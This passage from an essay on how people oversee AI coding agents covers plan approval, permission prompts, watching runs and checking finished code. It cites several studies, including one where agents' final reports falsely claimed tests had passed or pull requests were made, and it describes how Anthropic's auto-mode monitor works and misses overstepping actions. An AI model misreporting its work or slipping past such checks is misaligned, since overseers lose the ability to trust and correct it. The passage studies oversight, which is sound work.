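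A sample of ten people recruited through the researchers' contacts can't show how common this is. Usage data from an earlier system suggests that approval of a plan was a fairly weak sign that engineers would end up using the code. The software company Atlassian gave its engineers an agent called HULA, which proposed a plan for a task and wrote the code once an engineer approved. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) reports that HULA produced plans for 527 tasks and engineers approved 433 of them (82%). HULA then generated code for 376 tasks, but only 95 of those led to a pull request, a formal proposal to add code to a project. Engineers merged 56 of the pull requests.

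Only about 13% of the approved plans therefore ended in code that Atlassian kept. (Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests, so HULA had improved or was being used more.) In a separate test on the company's past tasks, the planner found on average 30% of what it should have. If the plans in everyday use were that incomplete, engineers approved many poor ones. They may not have noticed the gaps, or they may have thought it was worth letting the agent try, since they could throw the code away. The 82% approval rate doesn't show which explanation is right, and the approval rate for permission prompts has the same limitation.

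### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues used the interviews to design WAYPOINT, a tool that makes an agent's plan easier to question. The agent has to list the assumptions behind its plan, the evidence for each, and any sources it could not reach. It also has to explain its main decisions, name the alternatives it rejected, and set success criteria for each phase. The reviewer can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption or edit the text, then send everything back to the agent.

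Sixteen developers each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. They used WAYPOINT for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of either Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the other. The features were a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange bookmarks in a list. The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan, and never saw the code.

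They spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision with WAYPOINT and 8.2 minutes with plan mode, including the time the agent took to revise. They asked for the same number of revisions with both tools (21), but they put more into them. Felder and colleagues split the developers' comments and messages into 137 separate points, 83 with WAYPOINT and 54 with plan mode. What the developers raised also changed:

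| Subject | WAYPOINT | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Questions about the plan | 17 | 11 |
| The plan's layout or wording | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent should work | 2 | 8 |

The developers felt more in control with WAYPOINT (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3) and better able to judge the plan's assumptions. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own. Fifteen of the 16 said WAYPOINT helped them better understand what the agent would do. But they did not do significantly better on a quiz they answered from memory.

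The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the bookmark manager's existing code, so it could easily have missed a real improvement in how well the developers understood the plans. Still, feeling more in control does not show that they judged the plans better. They were more willing to hand over the work after a longer and more detailed review, which would be sensible if the review had removed the serious flaws. Nobody knows whether it had, because the researchers did not plant any flaws.

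The finished software also can't show whether reviewing a plan helped, because the researchers' tests of the required features were evidently too easy. Agents carried out all 32 plans without help, and every result passed. The 16 extra runs in which the agent had no plan also passed. One run passed although the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

The agents also followed more of the developers' own requests with WAYPOINT (31 of the 33 that reached the accepted plans, compared with 11 of 18). But WAYPOINT presented the plan differently and also gave special instructions to the agent that did the work. The higher figure may be due more to those instructions than to anything the reviewers did.

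### How often do reviewers catch a planted flaw?

None of these studies measures both how often developers refuse seriously flawed plans for software they know and how often they refuse sound ones. Felder and colleagues counted requests, and Atlassian counted approvals. The experiment on everyday jobs included flawed plans, but its participants were members of the public who reported whether they trusted the plans, and some of the flaws barely affected the result. The robot puzzles give a reasonable estimate of how often people reject wrong plans, though half of the plans were wrong and nothing was hidden.

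The closest thing to a test with planted flaws used writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks, such as summarizing a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, an AI system showed a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Participants gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

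Before giving feedback, some participants had to name an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, some did both, and some did neither. Participants who had to name an assumption accepted flawed work less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than those who did neither.

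The what-if question, which asks for something like Klein's mental simulation, did not seem to help, although people thought it was the more useful of the two questions. A possible reason is that imagining a step going wrong doesn't reveal that another step is missing, or that the whole plan is based on a false belief about the task.

I would not put much weight on this result, however, because a second analysis of the same experiment contradicts it.

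In a simple comparison, Ghosh and colleagues found that people who had looked for assumptions were the most accurate group. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group became the least accurate, and the order of the other groups and the effect of planting an error also reversed. Such a complete reversal may mean that one of the analyses coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. Unlike a developer approving an agent's plan, participants saw a finished draft along with the plan, so they may have spotted some errors in the draft.

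A good test of how well people review coding agents' plans would be difficult to build. The planted flaw has to still cause a failure when the agent carries out the plan, and a capable agent may add a missing step on its own. The omission in the credit card plan was a flaw for GPT-3.5, but a current model would probably look up the card number without being told. Flaws should also be fairly rare, since people who expect half the plans to be wrong will read more carefully than they do at work. Finally, the test needs many reviewers, because if 8 of 16 caught a flaw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

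### Why do people review plans so lightly?

The developers' explanation, that they can check later, is often reasonable. In the WAYPOINT experiment, an agent took an average of 15 minutes and $3.29 to carry out a plan from ordinary plan mode. A developer who has other work to do may lose less by letting the agent try and discarding a bad result than by spending 18 minutes on a thorough review. The developer who lost 30 minutes by skipping a section wasn't necessarily wrong to skip it. If the section would have taken three minutes to read, reading such sections saves time overall only if more than one in ten of them would prevent a 30-minute loss.

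Even when the work can be undone, the mistake may not show in the result. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to add new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but did not use them to work out which reviews were new. People found this hard to detect from the finished spreadsheet alone, but a diagram of the agent's steps showed it. Someone reading the plan beforehand could have asked how the agent would recognize old reviews.

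People also have to do the later check of the code. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed barely reviewed finished code, having already seen it described in the plan. That is reasonable for someone who reads plans closely. But someone who skims the plan because they can check the code later, and then skims the code because the plan looked fine, has not properly checked either.

Lack of knowledge explains other failures. A developer who read more carefully would still have missed the constraint in another team's wiki, unless they had thought to look there. Lack of knowledge probably also explains why so many people spoiled good plans for the everyday jobs, since they were trying to help but didn't know what the agent needed. Their failure to repair the currency plan is harder to classify, because the tutorial had given them the rule. They may have failed to understand it, forgotten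 it, or never compared it with the plan.

People who knew the rule but relied on the agent's tidy plan instead of applying it would be showing automation bias. On the editing screen, they could click to see a list of every action the agent could take, and its instructions. Recording who opened these before accepting the plan would separate people who didn't check from those who checked and still missed the flaw, much as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did with diagnoses. The developers who checked only whether an agent had understood their request may also have shown automation bias, because they left the agent to judge whether its proposal would work. But some of them may have had no better way to find out.

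Complacency in its original sense has the least support here. The people who trusted 87% of the flawed plans were working on one job at a time, with an agent they had only just started using. They had no second task like the joystick in the flight simulation, and no long run of good results to make them relax. They may still have been in a hurry, as people who do online studies for money often are. Among the developers, the closest case to complacency is the one who said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". That sounds more like habituation, since the repetition wore down the developer's attention.

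The five developers who accepted plans they didn't fully understand could still count as complacent if they checked less than the work required. Someone who skims a plan but reads every line of the code before using it has probably checked enough, as long as the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime. But a developer who intends to read the code and then ships it because the tests passed may not have.

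## Do people keep checking after they have approved a plan?

After approving a plan, a reviewer can watch the agent work, check the result, or both. Watching is the part of agent review most similar to the older monitoring experiments, because the agent keeps working without pausing for the person's input. Checking finished work is almost as similar, since the person again has to notice a fault that nobody has pointed out. Many developers who skim plans expect to catch any problems at one of these later stages.

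### Few developers watch

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and those who looked at its logs mostly just glanced at them. They tended to notice problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, though the other five described similar experiences.

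Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. That was probably reasonable at the time of the interviews, in July and August 2025. Agents now work alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45.

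Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, that watching a long agent run is harder than reviewing it afterwards, because the person has just as much to read and has to understand it before the agent moves on. In one system they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

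Checking during a run may not be worth the time either. Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes and goes off track in one run out of ten, at a random moment. If nobody looks until the end, a bad run wastes 22.5 minutes on average. Three evenly spaced checks would cut that to about 5.6 minutes, saving 17 minutes per bad run, or 1.7 minutes per run averaged over all runs. If each check takes the developer a minute, the three checks take longer than the time they save. The calculation changes if the agent can do lasting damage, but occasional checks may not prevent that, because an agent can delete a table in a second. Watching helps most with harm that builds up gradually, such as an agent sending one wrong email after another.

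So a developer who rarely watches may be watching about as often as they should. The interviews can't show whether this is true, because they didn't measure what the developers missed.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Five of the 17 developers used the plan to judge the finished work. They assumed the agent had followed it, so they could read the plan instead of much of the code. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. Dhanorkar and colleagues call shortcuts like this necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. Developers also have to reread the code after every correction, in case the agent has changed something else. They were stricter when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

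The shortcut works only if agents do what they plan to do. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does, and they saw an example in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

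Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents follow instructions of this kind. They analysed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four language models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Other versions of the plan added, removed or reordered stages, and some agents had no plan at all. Liu and colleagues scored each run by

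(share of stages covered × share in the right order × score for avoiding extra stages)^(1/3).

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed half the stages, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

GPT-5 mini often skipped the plan's reproduction test on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models often left out stages or did them in the wrong order. Departures weren't always harmful. Some agents fixed a bug only when they had no plan, because with the standard plan they wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to satisfy it. Still, all four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps helped further.

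These results are only indirect evidence about approved plans. The plans were standing instructions from the researchers, whereas in plan mode a coding agent writes the plan and the user approves it. The models were also much less capable than current ones, which may follow plans more faithfully.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studies agents' plans in 5,851 real sessions recorded by developers. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had said they would take. This figure may be too high. A language model picked out the planned steps from the agents' messages, and a check by hand found that about a fifth of the steps it listed weren't there, so agents may never have planned some of the "abandoned" steps. The figure could instead be too low, because the comparison used only broad types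 of action, such as reading or writing a file, and an agent that edited the wrong file would still seem to have followed its plan.

Developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Most departures from the plan may have been harmless or even sensible. Developers may also have missed the harmful ones, as we would expect if they were relying on the plan.

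### When the report repeats the plan

A developer who doesn't watch the run will often read the agent's final report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, reports covered only about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so reports inevitably left some actions out. But some claims had no basis in the record. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any, and another reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected existing work.

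The more an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the record of what it had done. Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured resemblance. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything its report shares with the plan must also be in the record, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the record. But when agents strayed furthest, their reports could have matched either the plan or the record, and they tended to match the plan.

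A developer who approves a plan and then reads the report without watching the run may therefore get much the same account twice, and take the second as confirmation of the first. This is a better candidate for complacency than just failing to watch the run, because the developer is relying on an assumption about the work instead of checking it. But neither the interviews nor the session records show how many defects people missed this way.

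### People who check and still miss the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what people miss in finished work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a hidden defect that the tests did not catch. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

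Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of these people had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far each review got, and their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

| How far the review got | Tasks |
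|---|---|
| The person ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The person recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to calculate what a member owed, and its code ignored refunds. A person could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, and neither would a general request for the agent to check its work.

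Only the six people who stopped at the required tests clearly did too little, because they knew the tests were incomplete. People also fell short in the 23 tasks with only general checks if we measure the share of necessary checks they made, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey do, but some may not have known which check was necessary. Skill seems to have mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. In the last nine tasks, people had the evidence in front of them, so checking more often would have helped only if they had also understood the evidence or known how to repair the code.

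There is some evidence that the same person checked more carefully on some tasks than on others. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a bug probably makes people feel thorough. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but the longer time includes the repair.

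People recognized a defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. They did not check more often, going beyond the required tests in 92% of first-round tasks and 91% of second-round ones. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, which may have taught them what sort of mistake to look for. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant received this feedback, leaving no group without it for comparison.

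Passing tests are weak evidence that an agent followed its instructions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately made 500 changes to the documented behaviour of software, and the existing tests passed every time. They chose changes that the tests wouldn't catch, so the result doesn't show how often tests miss real mistakes. It does show how easily software can pass its tests while doing something its documentation rules out.

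### What a visible failure changes

The experiment with hidden defects is also relevant to the first-failure effect, in which people pay more attention after a system has failed. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful, and that one correct task was enough to undo this.

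If they are right, the effect can be very short-lived. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the published counts are slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people fixed 40% of the 35 hidden defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. One more fix in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18%.

The 9.1% is also lower than we would expect if extra care had simply worn off. People fixed the hidden defect 39% of the time when it came before the visible failure in a round, so detection should have fallen back only to about that level. Something else must have lowered it further, such as a few weaker programmers in the group of six. Task difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups, because the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

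Across all tasks, people did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). This is some evidence against a lasting benefit, but everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round by the time they started the second. Many of the defects counted as "before" a failure therefore came after an earlier one.

### Confidence and better displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

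Participants in the first study ran three jobs at once, somewhat like the competing tasks in the flight simulation. In one job, the agent had to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Choosing not to follow up a warning sign comes close to complacency in the everyday sense. But nobody did the jobs one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show whether running three at once caused the mistakes.

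The second study compared summaries of what an agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time if they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time if they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so some of this gap may reflect how hard the mistakes were to find. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. They judged the answer by the process, much as the developers in the first study relied on plans, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when the series of steps is sensible.

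Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a better version of the list, with links to the evidence for each item, and tested it against the agent's ordinary record in the third study:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

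The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. Confidence rose more, especially among people who were wrong, though the size of that rise is very uncertain with so few people. A plausible cause is that the display showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even if the agent was mistaken.

Complacency doesn't explain these last errors well. Participants had nothing else to do, spent about four minutes on each answer and could search the web. Many checked something easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. They would have done better to check different things, and the display may have made this harder to realize.

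### From approving to interrupting

According to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people tend to stop reviewing every action as they gain experience with Claude Code, and step in only when they think they need to. Blockchain News reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used the tool for 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users are therefore moving from management by consent towards management by exception, in which the agent acts unless someone stops it.

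The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention, because a person usually has to look at a run to interrupt it. But it doesn't show that they watch more closely, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in a single turn. If turns became 1.8 times as long and users were as likely to interrupt in any given minute, the share of turns interrupted would rise from 5% to about 9%. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. The Decoder concluded from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

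Some of the change may not be due to experience. People who reached 750 sessions probably differed from other users at the start, perhaps because they had safer work to delegate. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the tool to suit preferences they already had. The study doesn't count the mistakes that users should have interrupted but didn't.

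Since then, automatic review has become the default on most subscription plans, so many people now supervise by interrupting the agent without having chosen to work that way. Anthropic presents automatic review as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks, but people are less likely to be watching when something goes wrong during such long runs.

*Comparing human oversight strategies for computer-use agents* (2026), by Chaoran Chen and colleagues, compared several ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. If this holds for coding agents, relying on interruption instead of permission prompts would not by itself make people much better or worse at correcting mistakes.

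### Which of these findings count as complacency?

Watching a run clearly counts as monitoring in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense, and so does checking finished work if we include inspection after the event. It is harder to show that people monitored too little and that performance suffered as a result:

| Finding | Less monitoring than required? | Worse performance as a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rarely watch runs | Unclear, since most runs were short | Not measured |
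| Developers judge the work by its plan | Probably, when the work is important | Not measured |
| People run only the required tests (6 tasks) | Yes, because they knew the tests were incomplete | Probably |
| People make only general checks (23 tasks) | Yes, if they knew what else to check | Probably, if they could have understood the result |
| A participant ignores the aquarium agent's choice of website | Yes, if the answer mattered | Unclear |
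| Experienced users approve actions automatically | Unclear, since many still interrupt | Not measured |

The people who ran only the required tests fit the description of complacency best, but they account for just 6 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. Even they may have had a reason to check so little. One participant in the experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to need much effort. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, a person who checks little because the stakes are low isn't necessarily complacent.

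Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. The older experiments make this plausible, but Passi and Singh's observations of the laboratory can't confirm it, because the researchers there set out to find agents' mistakes and reviewed each run afterwards.

The 23 tasks with only general checks are the most important to classify, because they make up more than half of the failures. Some participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests, then relied on what it produced. They let the agent decide what could be wrong with its own work, which is closer to automation bias than to complacency. A participant who reran the supplied example because they couldn't think of a better test showed neither automation bias nor complacency.

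## Which remedies does each explanation recommend?

If an explanation for careless review of agents is correct, removing the cause it identifies should improve review, so remedies can test the explanations. Reviewers who monitor too little should improve after seeing failures or when they have less other work. Habituated reviewers should improve with fewer and more varied prompts, and uninformed reviewers with prompts that have better content. Reviewers who can't foresee what a plan will do should improve with help predicting its effects.

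We can't always tell what caused a problem from the remedy that fixed it. Removing harmless prompts, for example, leaves people less tired, gives them less chance to form a habit, and makes dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain. If people then refused more dangerous requests, any of these changes could be the reason.

### Seeing failures and having less to do

The best evidence for exposure to failures as a remedy comes from the process-control experiments, in which people who had seen an aid fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Nobody seems to have tried this with permission prompts. A company could show half of its programmers a recorded session in which the agent deletes the wrong table, then compare how the two halves respond to a dangerous request.

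Nobody seems to have tested how competing work affects approvals either. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with some testers who have nothing to do except answer prompts.

### Fewer prompts

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan models how asking for more approvals could make an agent less safe. Software gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a person. The person catches every dangerous request up to a certain capacity, then becomes less reliable with each further request:

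reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity), but never below 0.2.

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch a dangerous action with a probability of 60% at the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
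|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan points out, this simulated result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. In the model, fresh reviewers also never make mistakes, but Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

In this model, extra requests do harm only if they are safer than the ones the reviewer already sees. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 gets 25 requests, five of them dangerous, and catches all five. If the software adds 100 harmless requests, spread evenly among the others, the reviewer will catch only about 2.4 of the five. But if 20 of the extra 100 are dangerous, the reviewer will catch about 12 of the 25 dangerous actions, compared with five if the software had let the extra 100 through without review. The model therefore supports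 removing harmless requests, which requires software that can recognize them.

Risky actions are harder to recognize if people disagree about what is risky. Turan reports that three personas played by a language model agreed only moderately on the 125 actions (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which doesn't measure how much people agree. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45.

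Some evidence suggests that people disagree too. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who answered every prompt let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, though the user hadn't asked it to, and the other 22 refused. So some approvals that researchers count as mistakes may be differences of opinion.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In the first, a model approved some actions itself, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18. They refused slightly fewer unrequested actions than people who saw all 18. In the second, another 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the prompts for unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt.

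The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people who set rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. They also blocked some actions automatically with "never" rules. Even counting those blocks, they stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people who answered every prompt. Yan can't say why. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

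These results show that fewer prompts don't automatically produce better decisions. They are a weak test of fatigue, since 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may not tire anyone. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be perfectly reliable. They are also a weak test of habituation, because answering seven fewer prompts would hardly undo a habit formed over years of clicking through dialogs. To test either explanation, researchers would need to run sessions with hundreds of prompts and remove harmless ones at random.

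Removing prompts to keep reviewers fresh also has limited benefit if even fresh reviewers approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Changing how prompts look might help more if people already have the habit of clicking "approve" when they start reviewing, as the research on security warnings suggests, but nobody has tested this with agents either.

### When to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to work out when best to interrupt a person during a long task. They first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. When something went wrong, people usually went through the same four stages: they checked whether the result was right, went back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

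The model estimates how long these stages would take for every possible position of the next check. For each position, the expected time is

time to confirm + (chance of an error) × (average time to diagnose, correct and redo) + expected time for the rest of the task.

The chance of an error depends on how likely the agent is to get each step right. One mistake makes every later result wrong, so a longer stretch without a check is more likely to end in a wrong result and takes longer to repair. The model works backward from the final step, which is always checked, to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

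Suppose an agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each. A person needs 10 seconds to confirm a result, and 5 seconds to inspect each step when looking for an error. If a run goes wrong, the first error is equally likely to be at any step. With a single check at the end, the person inspects 4.5 steps on average and the agent redoes 4.5, which takes 112.5 seconds. An extra check after the fourth step reduces this to 62.5 seconds. The extra check saves 50 seconds when a run goes wrong but adds 10 seconds to every run, so it saves time overall if more than one run in five contains an error.

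Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. People took an average of 229 seconds with the model's intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but people took 4.5% longer with them when it came late. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

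The average saving depends on how often the agent fails. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. The model for the shopping task used an 87.5% chance of the agent getting each of eight steps right, so about 66% of runs would go wrong. If the agent got 99% of steps right, only 8% of runs would go wrong, and the extra check in the example above would waste time. People who check a reliable agent less often can be following the best schedule, as Moray and Inagaki argued about monitoring.

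But this schedule minimizes time and ignores other harms. If the third step deletes the only copy of a customer's address, a check after the fourth step comes too late, even if the agent can redo its work quickly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could require checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

The model also assumes that people who check a result always notice if it is wrong, but in the preliminary study they failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The main results measure how quickly people finished, not how many errors careless reviewers would have missed, so they don't show whether complacency was a problem. They do suggest that a long history is hard to review. With intermediate checks, people spent 38% less time on each confirmation, and some said that a check at the end left them confused about which step to examine.

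### Better facts and help with prediction

The most common approval prompts in commercial products still show little more than a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Richer displays, such as comparisons of old and new text, usually appear for file edits, and requests to approve a plan show an abstract version of it. Commands therefore get the least explanation, even though their effects can be the hardest to see.

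The evidence for showing reviewers more facts is fairly good. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more of the relevant information, although it was uncertain whether also stating the consequences helped further. More information isn't always enough, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

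Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user could undo an action. This would help most if reviewers already choose sensibly where to focus their attention, because they could skim reversible actions and study the rest. It would barely help someone who clicks "approve" without reading. An experiment could distinguish these cases by showing half the participants whether each action was reversible and measuring whether they spent longer on the irreversible ones.

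Help with prediction can mean asking reviewers to imagine a plan's effects or showing them the effects. Asking has had little success so far. The what-if question in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment did not reliably help people catch errors. Reviewers may lack the knowledge to make the prediction. For example, a programmer who has never heard of the nightly label job won't think of it when a dialog asks "what could go wrong?"

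Showing reviewers a plan's effects might work better. An agent could delete the old address column in a copy of the web shop, let the copy run overnight, and report that the copy had printed no labels. The reviewer would then have to notice an abnormal number instead of foreseeing one. This would work only if the copy included the nightly job, and it would be too slow for most plans.

Displaying a plan's assumptions, as WAYPOINT does, is a form of help that takes fewer resources, but the WAYPOINT experiment didn't test whether developers caught more flaws.

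### Letting software answer the prompts

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, which removes most prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers refused 13.6%. The check's success rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the mode works. Claude Code allows some actions without checking them, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A second model checks shell commands and most other actions that reach outside the project. Its first check is quick and leans towards blocking, and any action it would block gets a more careful check. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

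The second look greatly reduces unnecessary blocks but lets more bad actions through:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic collected the 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. People had already caught some of them, so the 17% can't show that software reviews such actions better than a careful person does.

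In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users can judge what they meant better than the software can, so a person may still be useful for this kind of decision.

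Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours auto mode, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4% under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. But Anthropic didn't randomly assign people to these modes, and it had already warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, they would have kept manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm, and the gap would partly reflect differences in the work.

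The controlled experiment is better evidence, because the software and the testers judged the same commands. But it doesn't show whether the testers failed to read the commands or failed to understand them, because software that reads every request and can interpret shell commands would do better in either case.

Automated review may also create the conditions for complacency in its original sense, since the user now has a reliable system to watch and probably other work to do. Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. The user may then have to judge a difficult request after paying no attention for an hour.

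### Batch review, friction and rotation

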